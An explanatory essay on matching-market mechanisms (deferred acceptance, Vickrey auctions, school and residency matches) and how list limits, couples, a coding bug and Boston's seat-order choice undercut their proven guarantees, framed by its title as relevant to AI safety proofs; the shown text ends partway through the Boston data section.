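# How flawed implementations undo proven guarantees in matching markets, and what this implies for provable AI safety

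## Matching markets and what their theorems promise

A matching market assigns people to places, such as school seats or hospital posts, without relying on price alone. Public schools are a clear example. Che, Grenet and He (2025) note in *Allocating Students to Schools* that fees could in theory match demand to the number of seats at a popular school. But charging fees would contradict the principle of free public education, so a school system needs another way to decide who gets in.

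Hospitals pay their trainee doctors, but the wage comes with the post. Most new doctors in the United States get their first job, called a residency, through a clearinghouse, the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP). Applicants and training programmes rank each other, and the NRMP uses their lists to compute who goes where. The 2026 round filled 41,482 of its 44,344 positions, according to the NRMP's *2026 Main Residency Match By the Numbers* (2026). About 48,050 applicants submitted a certified list, according to the American Medical Association's *Largest Match Day on record* (2026).

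Radio spectrum is a borderline case of a matching market. Governments auction licences to use particular frequency bands, so money decides who gets them, but an ordinary competitive price is hard to establish. The economist Eric Maskin observed that US spectrum auctions often had only two or three serious bidders for a licence. Like a school board, the seller does not know what the participants want and has to ask them.

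In economics, a mechanism is a rule that turns participants' reports into an allocation and, in auctions, also into payments. A guarantee is a theorem that a mechanism has a certain property, for example that nobody gains by lying about their preferences, whenever stated conditions hold. The main guarantees date from 1961 to 1982, and their proofs are sound. Yet organisers who adopted these mechanisms have repeatedly lost the promised property or the policy goal behind it. These failures may bear on how far to rely on safety proofs for AI systems, but interpreting them correctly requires knowing exactly what was proved.

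### Deferred acceptance on a small market

*College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (Gale and Shapley, 1962) described deferred acceptance, the procedure at the centre of the field. Applicants apply to schools in order of preference, while each school provisionally holds its best applicants and rejects the rest.

In a simple example, schools a and b have one seat each, and three students apply. Students 1 and 2 prefer a to b, and student 3 wants only b. Each school ranks applicants in an order called its priority. School a ranks student 1 above student 2, and school b ranks student 2 first, then 3, then 1.

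1. Students 1 and 2 apply to a, and student 3 applies to b. School a holds 1 and rejects 2. School b has a single applicant and holds 3.
2. Student 2 applies to b, the next school on the list. School b compares 2 with 3, holds 2 and rejects 3.
3. Student 3 has no other school to try, so the applications stop and the held places become final.

Student 1 goes to a, student 2 goes to b, and student 3 is unmatched. Student 3 held the seat at b for one round, then lost it when a student with higher priority applied.

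### Stability

An assignment is stable if it has no blocking pair and places nobody somewhere unacceptable to them. An applicant and a school form a blocking pair if the applicant prefers the school to their own place, and the school has a free seat or admitted someone it ranks lower than the applicant. In the example, student 2 would rather be at a, but a admitted student 1, whom it ranks higher. Student 3 would rather be at b, but b admitted student 2, whom it ranks higher, so neither pair blocks. No other assignment in this market is stable. Student 1 and school a rank each other first, so they would block any assignment that didn't match them. With student 1 at a, student 2 and school b would block any assignment that didn't match them too.

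Where schools choose their own students, a blocking pair has a reason to make a private deal and ignore the official result. In many school systems, however, schools only apply priorities set by the authority. Stability then works as a fairness rule, which Che and colleagues call "no justified envy." Under this rule, no student misses out on a seat that went to someone with lower priority.

It is not obvious that a stable assignment always exists. Gale and Shapley gave a related problem in which one may not. Four boys must pair up as roommates. The first boy's top choice is the second, the second's is the third, and the third's is the first. All three rank the fourth boy last. Whoever is paired with the fourth would rather room with either of the other two, and one of those two ranks him first, so no pairing is stable.

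Gale and Shapley proved that a stable assignment always exists when applicants are on one side and schools on the other, by showing that deferred acceptance finds one. No student applies to the same school twice, so the procedure must end. With n students and n one-seat schools, it ends within n² − 2n + 2 rounds. If a student prefers some school to the place they got, they must have applied to it earlier and been rejected for applicants it ranked higher. A school replaces an applicant it is holding only with one it ranks higher, so everyone it finally admits also ranks above the rejected student, and the student and school do not form a blocking pair.

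Their second, stronger theorem is that every applicant does at least as well under deferred acceptance as under any other stable assignment. A school is *possible* for a student if some stable assignment sends the student there. The proof shows that the procedure never rejects a student from a possible school. If it ever did, there would be a first time, when some school A rejected a student s because students it ranks higher filled its seats. A stable assignment with s at A would have to push one of those students, t, out of A. But t likes A better than every other school except those that rejected t earlier, and none of those was possible for t. So t would end up somewhere worse than A, and t and A would form a blocking pair. If schools instead make the offers and students hold them, the outcome is the best stable one for the schools.

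### Strategy-proofness

All of this assumes that the students' lists are truthful. A mechanism is strategy-proof if no participant can do better by misreporting preferences. Let φᵢ(Pᵢ, P₋ᵢ) be the place student i gets by submitting the true list Pᵢ while the others submit P₋ᵢ. The mechanism is strategy-proof for students if, according to Pᵢ, φᵢ(Pᵢ, P₋ᵢ) is at least as good as φᵢ(P′ᵢ, P₋ᵢ) for every student i, every false list P′ᵢ and every set of lists P₋ᵢ from the others. A student can therefore submit the true list without guessing what others will submit.

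Dubins and Freedman (1981), in *Machiavelli and the Gale-Shapley Algorithm*, proved that deferred acceptance has this property for the applicants. The order in which students apply does not affect the final assignment, so their argument lets the liar, whom they call Machiavelli, apply after all the others have settled. If there are as many students as universities and each university has one seat, exactly one university, W, has received no applications by then, and the process ends as soon as someone applies to W. Machiavelli then applies somewhere, whichever student that university rejects applies elsewhere, and so on.

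The key lemma concerns two sets of applications that Machiavelli might make, one contained in the other. If Machiavelli makes all the applications in the larger set, then every application and rejection that the smaller set would have caused still happens, whatever the order. Suppose Machiavelli would get the fourth choice by being honest but could get the second by lying. Suppose first that the lie lists only the top two universities. Because the lie succeeds, the process ends with an application to W. An honest Machiavelli applies to the same two universities and to the third choice, so by the lemma the application to W still happens. It ends the process with Machiavelli holding a place at one of the top three, which contradicts the assumption that all three reject an honest Machiavelli. A lie that also lists worse universities along the way fails too, since extra applications can only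 add rejections.

Roth (1982), in *The Economics of Matching*, proved the same result by another route and also found its limit, which is that no mechanism that always produces a stable assignment makes honesty the best policy for everyone on both sides. Roth (2007), in the survey *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms*, proves this limit with only two participants on each side. Student x prefers school c and student y prefers school d, while c prefers y and d prefers x. There are two stable assignments, one giving both students their favourite and one giving both schools theirs. A stable mechanism has to pick one of them. If it picks the students' favourite, school c can declare x unacceptable, which leaves the schools' favourite as the only stable assignment. If it picks the schools' favourite, student x can declare d unacceptable, which leaves only the students' favourite.

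In school choice, strategy-proofness therefore holds only for applicants. In the 1982 paper, Roth thought this tolerable because institutions' rankings tend to follow grades and scores, and courts can examine them, so institutions have less room to lie undetected. Dubins and Freedman proved that applicants who lie together cannot all get strictly better places, but they also gave an example from Gale in which one of two liars gains and the other loses nothing.

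### The second-price auction

In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), Vickrey proposed a single-item auction with an analogous guarantee. Everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If the top bids are 10 and 8, the winner pays 8.

Honest bidding is optimal because a bidder's bid determines whether they win but not what they pay. Let v be what the item is worth to a bidder and h the highest rival bid. Winning gains the bidder v − h and losing gains nothing, so the bidder wants to win exactly when h is below v, and bidding v achieves that. A lower bid changes the result only when h falls between the bid and v, in which case the bidder misses a profitable purchase. A higher bid changes it only when h falls between v and the bid, in which case the bidder wins at a loss.

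In the usual sealed auction, the winner pays their own bid, so everyone has to bid below their value, by an amount that depends on the competition. Vickrey worked out a simple case in which all bidders' values are drawn uniformly from the same range. With N bidders, the equilibrium bid is (N − 1)/N of one's value, or half with two bidders and nine tenths with ten. Bidders don't need to make this calculation under the second-price rule.

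Economists later extended the rule to several items at once with the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism. The auctioneer picks the allocation with the highest total reported value and charges each winner the amount by which their presence reduces the other bidders' total reported value. Honesty is still optimal. A bidder's payoff equals their own value for the allocation plus everyone else's reported value for it, minus a sum the bidder cannot influence. If the bidder reports honestly, the auctioneer picks the allocation that maximises this payoff.

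Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, asked why hardly anyone uses this general version. In one example, a government sells two spectrum licences. Bidder 1 will pay $2 billion for the pair and nothing for one alone, while bidders 2 and 3 will each pay $2 billion for a single licence. The mechanism gives the licences to bidders 2 and 3. Without bidder 2, the other bidders could get at most $2 billion of value, and with bidder 2, bidder 3 still gets $2 billion. Bidder 2's presence therefore takes nothing from the others, so bidder 2 pays nothing. The same holds for bidder 3, so the government earns nothing, even though every bidder was honest and the licences went where they were worth most.

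### Why professions and cities adopted these rules

American medicine adopted a central match because its open market had broken down. According to Roth's 2007 survey, hospitals competing for trainees hired earlier and earlier, until by 1945 they were customarily signing students almost two years before graduation. Medical schools responded by withholding information about students until a fixed date. Hiring then became a short scramble in which students had to answer each offer at once, before they knew what other offers they would get. The clearinghouse, now the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), made its first matches in 1952, a decade before Gale and Shapley published deferred acceptance. Roth later showed that its algorithm was equivalent to deferred acceptance with hospitals making the offers. In 1998, after a crisis of confidence over whether the match served students, the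 NRMP switched to a version in which applicants propose to hospitals.

When regions of Britain's National Health Service set up their own matches, each chose a different algorithm. Those that produced unstable assignments largely failed, while the stable ones survived. This suggests that stability helps a match last, though the regions also differed in other ways. Roth and a colleague later compared the two kinds of algorithm in laboratory experiments.

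Admissions to New York City's high schools were congested. Students applied to five of more than 600 programmes. Some received several offers, while many others got none and went wherever administrators put them. Some schools also concealed seats to fill later with students they preferred. In 2003–04 the city moved its more than 90,000 entering students a year to deferred acceptance, a redesign that Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth, who worked on it, describe in *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences* (2009).

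Boston already had a central mechanism, but it could leave students worse off for ranking schools truthfully. It permanently filled as many first choices as it could before considering any second choices. In the example market, this rule gives b to student 3 in the first round. Student 2 is rejected by a and left unassigned because b is already full, but could have had b by falsely ranking it first. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006), in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, looked for families harmed by this rule. Of 15,135 students, 2,910 listed as their top two choices schools that each had more first-choice applicants than seats, which wastes the second choice whatever the family's real preferences. Of those 2,910, 782 ended up unassigned, including 63 who would have got a school on their list if they had left off their second choice.

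Sixty-three is a small number, but it includes only people harmed by one particular mistake. Meanwhile, a parents' group in the city was coaching its members to avoid that mistake. In July 2005 the Boston School Committee voted to adopt deferred acceptance, largely because a strategy-proof mechanism would treat informed and uninformed families alike. The new system first assigned students for September 2006.

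### Four links between a theorem and an outcome

Gale and Shapley admitted that they had entered a world of "mathematical make-believe" when they moved from colleges to marriages. Each guarantee above is conditional, and applying it to a real student's placement involves four things that can go wrong while the theorem remains true: the procedure, the inputs, participants' behaviour and the purpose. An error in any of the first three violates a condition of the theorem, so the promised property may be lost, whereas a wrong purpose harms the policy even though the property holds.

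The theorems' guarantees apply only to the procedure in the proof. A programmer who made each school's acceptances final at the end of every round would turn deferred acceptance into Boston's old mechanism, losing both stability and strategy-proofness. Organisers do not always know what they are running. Elliott Peranson, who worked on the residency match in the 1970s, told Roth about its recently computerised system, "I'm not sure anyone knew what the computer programs really did". Sometimes the market requires a different procedure from the one in the proof. More than a thousand people a year enter the residency match as members of couples who want posts near each other, and when couples take part, a stable assignment may not exist. The NRMP's current algorithm repairs blocking pairs one at a time, which nearly always works, but the 1962 theorem does not cover it.

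The guarantees also require correct inputs. Deferred acceptance works from recorded preference lists, priorities and seat numbers, and its result is stable relative to those records. If the clearinghouse has a student's priority wrong, the assignment will be stable for the recorded priorities but may not be for the true ones. In the example market, a single false claim can change the assignments of students who made no error.

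Strategy-proofness means that no applicant can do better by submitting a dishonest list, but a fair number submit one anyway. The theorems also cover only people acting alone. In Ausubel and Milgrom's auction, suppose bidders 2 and 3 value a licence at only $0.5 billion each. They lose to bidder 1 if both bid honestly, but if they agree to bid $2 billion each, both win and neither pays anything. Vickrey named the absence of collusion as a condition from the start.

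Checking the software and the data will not show whether a mechanism serves its purpose, because everything can work as proved and the result still disappoint. This happened with the free spectrum licences and, to a lesser degree, with New York's school match. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues estimated that about 1,500 eighth graders there, 1.9 percent of their sample, could have moved to schools they preferred without harming anyone, had the city been able to learn the same preferences without a strategy-proof mechanism. Dropping stability as well would have helped roughly 4,300 more. New York could reasonably accept these losses, since without strategy-proofness and stability it might not have had honest lists or cooperative schools. Rural hospitals in the United States, which often cannot fill their training posts, get no comparable benefit. Roth proved in 1986 that a hospital with empty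 posts in one stable assignment receives exactly the same doctors in every stable assignment, so a government that wants more doctors in those hospitals cannot get them by switching to a different stable mechanism.

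## Deployed procedures that differ from the proved ones

Authorities that adopt deferred acceptance rarely run exactly the procedure that Gale and Shapley described. Some changes are deliberate. For example, many school systems limit how many schools a family may list, and the American residency match lets couples apply together. Economists can read these new rules and work out which theorems still apply. Other changes are programming mistakes, which are harder to catch because everyone involved believes that the program runs the proved procedure.

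### Limits on the length of a list

The theorem that applicants cannot gain by lying assumes that they may list every school they would accept. If the authority limits the list to a few schools, the theorem no longer applies. *Constrained School Choice* (Haeringer and Klijn, 2008) illustrates this with an example of four students and three schools.

| Student | Preferences, best first |
|---|---|
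| Ana | South, North, East |
| Ben | North, South, East |
| Carla | North, South, East |
| Dan | South, East, North |

| School | Seats | Priority, highest first |
|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | Ana, Ben, Carla, Dan |
| South | 2 | Carla, Dan, Ana, Ben |
| East | 1 | Dan, Ana, Ben, Carla |

When students submit full and honest lists, Ana and Dan apply first to South, while Ben and Carla apply first to North. North holds Ben and rejects Carla, who then applies to South. South ranks Carla and Dan above Ana, so Ana loses her seat there and applies to North, where she has the highest priority and displaces Ben. South also rejects Ben, and he ends up at East.

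Now suppose the authority lets each student list only two schools, and all four students list their true top two. Everything happens as before until South rejects Ben. He has no third school on his list, so he is unassigned and the seat at East stays empty. He would have got that seat if he had listed North and East.

Listing North and East is not always best for Ben either. East is the best he can get when the others submit their honest top two. If Dan puts East first instead, Ben can get North, his favourite. If Dan puts East first and Ana puts North first, the best Ben can get is South. Any list of two leaves out one of the three schools, and Ben has to decide which one before he knows what the others have submitted. No single list is best for him whatever the others submit, so the mechanism is no longer strategy-proof.

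Part of the guarantee survives a limit on list length. Haeringer and Klijn prove that, whichever schools a student lists, the student can never lose by ranking them in true order of preference. The proof treats the listed schools as if they were the only acceptable ones. The list in true order is then complete and honest, so the original theorem covers it. The limit therefore makes families work out which schools to list, but they can still rank those schools honestly. It makes no difference to a student who would accept only a few schools anyway, or to one who is certain of a place at one of their top few.

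A limit on list length can also make the assignment unstable. Deferred acceptance still produces an assignment that is stable for the lists it receives, but those lists may leave out schools that the students wanted. Haeringer and Klijn give an example with three students, three one-seat schools and a limit of two schools per list. Call the students Eva, Finn and Gus. Finn wants a place at Hill School, which has admitted Gus even though it ranks Finn higher, so Finn and Hill are a blocking pair. But Finn would gain nothing by listing Hill, because Gus would then lose the seat and apply to Lake School, where he would displace Eva. Eva would apply to Hill, which ranks her above Finn, and Finn would lose the seat. None of the three students can do better by changing only their own list, so the unstable assignment is an equilibrium outcome.

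The limit is only part of the cause of such outcomes. Haeringer and Klijn prove that any equilibrium under a short limit remains an equilibrium under a longer one or with no limit. But with no limit, every family also has an honest list that is always a best choice, so families have no reason to play the bad equilibrium. Boston's old mechanism does better in the same theoretical analysis, because all its equilibria produce stable matchings at any limit. That result assumes that families know one another's preferences and respond to them perfectly, and many Boston families evidently did not.

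In *Constrained School Choice*, Calsamiglia, Haeringer and Klijn (2009) tested how people respond to a limit on the number of schools they can list. They ran sessions with 864 students at two universities in Barcelona. In each session, 36 people competed for 36 seats at seven schools. Participants earned up to 16 euros depending on the school they got, and each had top priority at one "district school". Under deferred acceptance, anyone who listed their district school was sure of a seat there or at a school higher on their list. Participants could list all seven schools in some sessions but only three in others.

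With the limit, more people misreported their preferences, mostly by listing their district school when it was not among their true top three. The number of blocking pairs rose under deferred acceptance but stayed lower than under the other two mechanisms in the experiment. More people also ended up at their district school, which matters to cities that use school choice to mix neighbourhoods. However, fewer people submitted a dominated list, one that can never give a better result than some other available list and sometimes gives a worse one. Calsamiglia and her co-authors think the risk of ending up without a school made people think harder.

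The direction of these effects is probably right, but their size is less certain. The sessions with a limit took place in 2006 and those without one in 2008, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Anyone left unassigned received only a 3-euro participation fee, whereas a real school system usually offers unassigned students a second round. The experimenters deliberately left out a second round because they thought that missing every school on the list is worse for a real family than a few euros could represent.

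### How common limits are, and New York's

Neilson reviewed admissions in 149 countries in *The Rise of Coordinated Choice and Assignment Systems in Education Markets* and found that 60 percent of them had at least one centralised system. Sirguiado and Xie (2026) cite this survey in *Credibility in School Choice* when they report that more than 80 percent of centralised systems in primary and secondary education limit how many schools applicants can list. This figure is best read as approximate, because Neilson counted countries, and a country with several systems can appear in more than one category.

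Unlimited lists are rare. Among countries with a nationwide system, Neilson found that only Chile combined an unlimited list with a strategy-proof mechanism in primary education. Chile, Hungary and Romania did so in secondary education, and Oman, Papua New Guinea and Sri Lanka did so in higher education.

However, most of the countries that limit lists may have had no guarantee to lose. Boston's old mechanism gives families a reason to misreport even without a limit, and a limit adds another. Of the 36 countries with centralised primary admissions, half used Boston's old mechanism somewhere, and only 17 percent used deferred acceptance. Of the 58 with centralised secondary admissions, 47 percent used Boston's old mechanism and 21 percent used deferred acceptance. For many countries, Neilson could not tell which mechanism they used.

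When New York City moved to deferred acceptance, it weakened the mechanism's guarantee of strategy-proofness by letting students list at most twelve of several hundred programmes. About 25 percent of students listed twelve in 2003–04, and by the early 2020s about 38 percent did, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC middle and high school admissions are changing* (2024). The mechanism was strategy-proof in practice for the majority who listed fewer, because they could have added more. Among the rest, anyone who wanted a thirteenth programme had to decide what to leave out, and only the weaker result about the order of the list applied to them.

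The city dropped the limit in autumn 2024, and *The high school hunt* (Zimmer, 2026) tells families applying for places in 2027 that they can add as many schools as they like. NYC Public Schools' advice page, *High School*, recommends listing at least twelve programmes in true order of preference and adds, "There is no better strategy!" This advice matches the theorem now that the limit is gone. Under the limit, it was good advice about the order but did not help a family with more than twelve favourites choose which ones to list. The guarantee still covers only the main match, because charter schools, the eight schools with an entrance test and the LaGuardia arts school admit students separately.

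The harm done by the limit is hard to measure. In the last round before the change, just over 3,000 of nearly 71,000 applicants received no offer from a school they had listed, and Chalkbeat expected removing the limit to change little. But a count of unassigned students misses some of the harm, because a student who replaced an ambitious choice with a safe one, and then got the safe one, appears in the city's figures as a success. Many families, though, struggled to find even twelve programmes they liked. One Brooklyn mother told Chalkbeat that twelve was "more than enough", and for a family like hers the limit did not affect the guarantee.

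### Couples in the residency match

The residency match differs from the proved procedure for a different reason. The original procedure cannot handle a couple's preference about a pair of posts. The NRMP could have ignored these preferences, but couples would then have had a reason to arrange posts outside the match.

A small example shows why couples can leave no stable assignment to find. Suppose two hospitals, City and County, have one post each. Kim and Lee are a couple, and the only arrangement they will accept is Kim at City and Lee at County. Max is single and prefers City to County. City ranks Kim above Max, and County ranks Max above Lee. Every possible assignment fails:

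- If Kim and Lee get the two posts, Max has nothing. County prefers Max to Lee, so Max and County form a blocking pair.
- If Max goes to County, City has an empty post, and Max would rather be there.
- If Max goes to City, County's post is empty. The couple want both posts, City prefers Kim to Max, and County has room for Lee.
- If nobody gets a post, Max and either hospital would make a deal.

Deferred acceptance can also go wrong when a stable assignment exists. *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* (Roth and Peranson, 1999) traces the problem to the step where a hospital rejects someone. In a market without couples, a hospital never regrets a rejection, because it gives up an applicant it is holding only for a better one. But suppose Kim and Lee apply as a couple. One hospital rejects an applicant in order to hold Kim, and another hospital then drops Lee. The couple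 move on to the next pair on their list, so Kim withdraws. The first hospital now has an empty post and has already rejected an applicant it wanted.

In a market with couples, several other theorems fail along with the guarantee that a stable assignment exists. There may be no stable assignment that is best for all applicants. Different stable assignments may fill different posts, so a hospital with vacancies is no longer guaranteed the same doctors in every stable assignment. The theorem that applicants do best by ranking honestly does not cover these markets.

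Roth and Peranson concluded that none of the existing theorems applied directly to the NRMP match, which had several complications. Couples made up about 4 percent of applicants in the years they studied. Between 8 and 12 percent of applicants submitted extra lists because the second-year post they wanted required a separate first-year post. About 7 percent of residency programmes asked the NRMP to transfer their unfilled posts to other programmes, and a handful of programmes wanted an even number of residents.

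The old algorithm dealt with these complications by repair. It first ran deferred acceptance with the hospitals proposing and ignored most of the special cases. Then it looked for blocking pairs and fixed them one at a time. The new algorithm, which the NRMP first used in March 1998, puts applicants first and does its repairs along the way:

1. All posts start empty. The computer takes one applicant and works down that person's list until it reaches a residency that has a free post or prefers the newcomer to someone it is holding.
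2. Anyone displaced then applies down their own list in the same way. If the displaced person belongs to a couple, the computer also withdraws the partner, records the post that the partner has left, and works down the couple's joint list of pairs.
3. When no displaced applicants are waiting, the computer turns to the recorded posts. For each one, it finds the applicants who would form a blocking pair with that residency and lets them apply again from the top of their lists.
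4. When nothing is waiting, there are no blocking pairs among the people who have entered so far. The computer then adds the next applicant.

In a market without couples or linked posts, these steps give the same result as applicant-proposing deferred acceptance. With couples, they might cycle forever, so the design includes a check for loops. If the steps finish, the assignment is stable, but the NRMP cannot be certain in advance that they will finish.

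Roth and Peranson tested how serious these risks were on lists that applicants and hospitals had submitted in 1987 and from 1993 to 1996. One concern was the order in which the algorithm processes participants, which makes no difference in ordinary deferred acceptance but can change who gets which post when there are couples. Reversing the order in which the old algorithm processed residency programmes had its largest effect in 1994, when four of 22,353 applicants got a different result. There was no sign that the order favoured any group. Roth and Peranson also ran different versions of the new algorithm on these lists, and every version found a stable assignment every time. The NRMP itself had found one each year since at least the mid-1970s.

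They also found few opportunities for anyone to gain by misreporting, which they attributed to applicants' short lists. Interviews take time, so each applicant visits and ranks only a small fraction of the available residencies. When lists are this short, a large market has very few stable assignments, so there is little to gain by pushing the result from one to another. This explanation would need checking again if applicants began to interview much more widely.

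Roth and Peranson compared their work to building a suspension bridge, where simple physics gives the shape of the cables but engineers still have to measure the soil and the wind. For the residency match, the evidence for stability and honest ranking comes from tests and past rounds, guided by theorems about a simpler market. This evidence is good, but it supports a weaker claim than a proof would, since next year's lists could in principle be the first to have no stable assignment.

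The NRMP's advice to applicants does not dwell on this distinction. In *How the physician residency Match algorithm favors applicants* (Murphy, 2025), its chief of match operations says that moving a less preferred programme up the list does not change an applicant's overall chance of matching. That is sound advice for most people, though with couples in the market it rests partly on the tests. She also says that between 93 and 95 percent of couples matched in each of the past five years. That is reassuring for couples, but it does not show that the assignments were stable, because an unstable assignment could have filled just as many posts.

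### A bug in published code

Roth and Peranson tested their algorithm because they knew the theorems did not fully cover it. The economists Aytek Erdil and Haluk Ergin had no similar reason to doubt the code behind their 2008 paper on ties in school priorities.

Many schools give the same priority to large groups of students, such as everyone who lives nearby. A city usually breaks these ties by lottery before it runs deferred acceptance, which then treats the lottery order as if it were a real ranking. As a result, two students may each prefer the other's school but be unable to trade, even when the trade would violate nobody's real priority. Erdil and Ergin's method starts from the result of deferred acceptance and looks for groups of students who can trade seats so that each gets a school they prefer. It allows a trade only if each student has the highest priority at their new school,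 or ties for it, among all the students who prefer that school to their current one. This condition keeps the assignment stable.

To apply the condition, the program has to track which students still want which schools. Demeulemeester (2026), in *Comment on 'What's the Matter with Tie-Breaking'*, found that it did this incorrectly. When a student moved to a better school, the program removed them from the list of students who wanted that school but left them on the lists for schools they ranked between their old and new ones. A later trade could therefore move them to one of those schools, which they liked less than the one they already had.

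Demeulemeester shows the error in a market of four students and four one-seat schools. Student 2 starts at a and prefers b, then c, then a. Student 2 trades with student 4 and gets b. The program should stop there, but it still lists student 2 as wanting c, so it makes a second trade that gives c to student 2 and b to student 3. Student 2 prefers b to c, and b ranks student 2 above student 3, so student 2 and b form a blocking pair. The corrected code removes the student from the list of every school that the student ranks between the new school and the old one.

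Demeulemeester then ran both versions on simulated markets with 1,000 students and 20 schools. The original code produced an unstable assignment in only 2 of 25,200 cases. But the two versions produced different assignments in 90.6 percent of the cases where trades could improve on deferred acceptance. The paper had slightly overstated the share of students who benefit from the trades and understated how far those students move up their lists. In some settings, the corrected code improved students' average rank by around 5 percent over the original. The paper's general conclusions from the simulations still held, and its theorems were unaffected.

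The error was in research code and affected published estimates, not anyone's school place. It still shows how poorly an obvious check can perform. Testing every result for blocking pairs would have found a problem in only 2 of 25,200 cases, and the tester might have concluded that the program was almost perfect. A better test would have checked whether every student in each trade had moved to a school they preferred. In the four-student example, the program fails that test at the second trade. The code had been public since 2019, so any researcher could have run such a test, but the correction did not appear until 2026.

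### Programs with machine-checked proofs

Formal verification is a more thorough way to rule out coding errors. A computer checks a proof that a program meets its specification, the exact statement of what it is supposed to do. The proof covers every possible input, so it does not depend on choosing the right tests. Researchers have written such a proof for Gale and Shapley's procedure in Isabelle, a program for checking mathematical proofs, and others have verified auction programs. If Erdil and Ergin had tried to prove that every trade in their code leaves each participant better off, the proof would have failed until they fixed the faulty records.

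Formal verification shows that the procedure that runs matches the one in the theorem. It doesn't check the inputs, the participants' behaviour or the purpose. Even what it shows about the procedure depends on what the specification includes. New York could have verified software that accepted at most twelve choices per student and then ran deferred acceptance correctly. The proof would have been valid, but a student who wanted to list thirteen programmes would still have had to guess which one to leave out.

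Nobody could prove that the residency match algorithm always returns a stable assignment, because for some preference lists none exists. A verifier could try to prove that any assignment the algorithm returns is stable, but would then need a separate rule for any year when it returns nothing.

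## How Boston's seat order cancelled its neighbourhood priority

Boston's school assignment program ran deferred acceptance correctly for years but failed to deliver one of the city's main policies. The city had promised children priority at half the seats in schools near their homes, but the program filled seats in an order that left these children with almost no advantage. Stability and strategy-proofness held throughout, so checking for either property would not have revealed the problem.

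### The 1999 compromise

Bostonians had argued since 1974 over how far children should travel to school. That year, a judge's desegregation plan required the city to bus more than 17,000 students. A 1988 plan let families choose schools within one of three large zones. Each school gave priority to children in its walk zone, the area within walking distance, but also had to keep its racial make-up close to a target. In 1999 the School Committee removed race from the rules. Nearby children could then have filled every seat at a popular school and shut out families whose own neighbourhoods had too few seats. The committee therefore cut walk-zone priority from all of a school's seats to half.

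Boston's policy applied the walk-zone preference to half of each school's seats. "The remaining seats are open to students outside of the walk zone," according to the policy document quoted in *The Demise of Walk Zones in Boston* (Dur, Kominers and colleagues, 2013). The superintendent hoped the plan would satisfy both families who wanted a school close by and those who wanted a wide choice.

The 1999 policy did not specify what economists call a precedence order, the order in which a school fills its different types of seat. A child who lives nearby and has a good lottery number qualifies for both kinds, so the order determines which kind the child uses up.

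The city's software team set the seat order when Boston adopted deferred acceptance in 2005. As Sönmez explains in *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), the team wanted to run the standard procedure, which uses one ranking of applicants per school. It therefore split each school into two schools of half the size, one with neighbourhood priority and one without. Families ranked schools without knowing about the halves, so the program had to choose which half each child would try first. It sent nearby children to the priority half first. It is unclear whether the city's earlier mechanism had the same flaw between 2000 and 2005.

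### One school with 100 seats

*Reserve Design* (Dur, Kominers and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the effect with a single school that has 100 seats, 100 applicants from nearby and 100 from elsewhere. A lottery ranks all 200 applicants, with 1 the best number. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the nearby children draw the odd numbers from 1 to 199 and the others draw the even numbers from 2 to 200.

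With no neighbourhood priority, the school admits numbers 1 to 100. Half of them are nearby children, so each group gets 50 seats.

Now suppose 50 seats carry neighbourhood priority and the school fills those first. They go to the 50 nearby children with the lowest numbers, which are the odd numbers from 1 to 99. The other 50 seats are then open to everyone left. The lowest number among the remaining nearby children is 101, while children from outside the neighbourhood still hold every even number from 2 upwards, so the open seats go to the even numbers from 2 to 100. The school has admitted numbers 1 to 100, the same children it would have admitted with no priority.

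If the school fills the open seats first, they go to numbers 1 to 50, of whom 25 live nearby. The other 75 nearby children compete for the 50 priority seats, which go to those with odd numbers from 51 to 149. The school ends up with 75 nearby children and 25 others. This is halfway between the 50 nearby children it would have admitted with no priority and the 100 it would have admitted with priority at every seat. A real lottery would not spread the numbers so evenly, but it would give about the same results on average.

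Filling the priority seats first gives them to nearby children whose lottery numbers would have got them in anyway. Sönmez calls the resulting policy a minimum guarantee. Nearby children are sure of 50 seats if enough of them apply, which helps them only at schools where they would otherwise have won fewer than 50. Filling the open seats first gives them priority seats in addition to the seats they win in open competition.

 

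Dur and colleagues prove that, when a whole city uses deferred acceptance, a school that fills a priority seat after an open one, instead of before it, never ends up with fewer nearby children. The citywide number of children at local schools can still fall, because displaced children apply elsewhere and may displace others from their own local schools. In Boston's data, the citywide number rose in every grade studied.

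### Two disadvantages in the open competition

When the school fills its priority seats first, the nearby children who are left are at a disadvantage for two reasons. Their group has shrunk, so in the example 50 of them compete with 100 children from elsewhere. They also have poor lottery numbers, because the nearby children with good numbers already have seats.

A second lottery for the open seats would separate the two effects. With new numbers, the 50 remaining nearby children would win about a third of the 50 open seats, or 17, bringing the nearby children's total to 67. So about 17 of the 25 seats that nearby children lose in the example are due to the bad numbers, and the other 8 are due to the smaller group.

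In Boston, by contrast, most of the loss would have remained even without the bad lottery numbers. Among applicants to K1, the entry grade for four-year-olds, a second lottery would have raised the share placed near home from 46.6 to 48.4 percent, while filling the open seats first would have raised it to 54.8 percent. A second lottery also leaves slightly more children without a place at any school they listed.

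### What the theorems covered

Both guarantees of Boston's mechanism held. Families could list as many schools as they liked, so the mechanism was fully strategy-proof. The city was therefore right to advise parents on its application form to list schools in their true order of preference.

The assignments were also stable for the priorities at each seat. In the example, nearby child 101 misses out when the school fills priority seats first. Every priority seat has gone to a nearby child with a better number, and every open seat to someone with a better number, so child 101 and the school are not a blocking pair. When the school fills open seats first, child 52 from elsewhere misses out. The open seats have gone to children with better numbers, and every nearby child ranks higher for the priority seats, so child 52 and the school are not a blocking pair either.

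Both orders therefore satisfy the theorems, but one admits 25 more nearby children. Stability requires the school to respect the priorities at each seat, not to admit a particular number of nearby children. *Overlapping Reserves without a Common Priority* (2026), a paper on school choice in Chile, gives a similar result for schools with several classes of reserved seat. Reversing the order of the classes can change who gets in, but it preserves strategy-proofness and four other proved properties. It violates only one further property, "class precedence", which concerns the order itself.

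### Boston's applicants from 2009 to 2012

Dur and colleagues took the lists that Boston families submitted over four years and reran the assignment under different rules. They could reuse the same lists because the mechanism was strategy-proof, so families had no reason to submit different ones when the priorities changed. As a check, the researchers reproduced 98 percent of the city's actual assignments.

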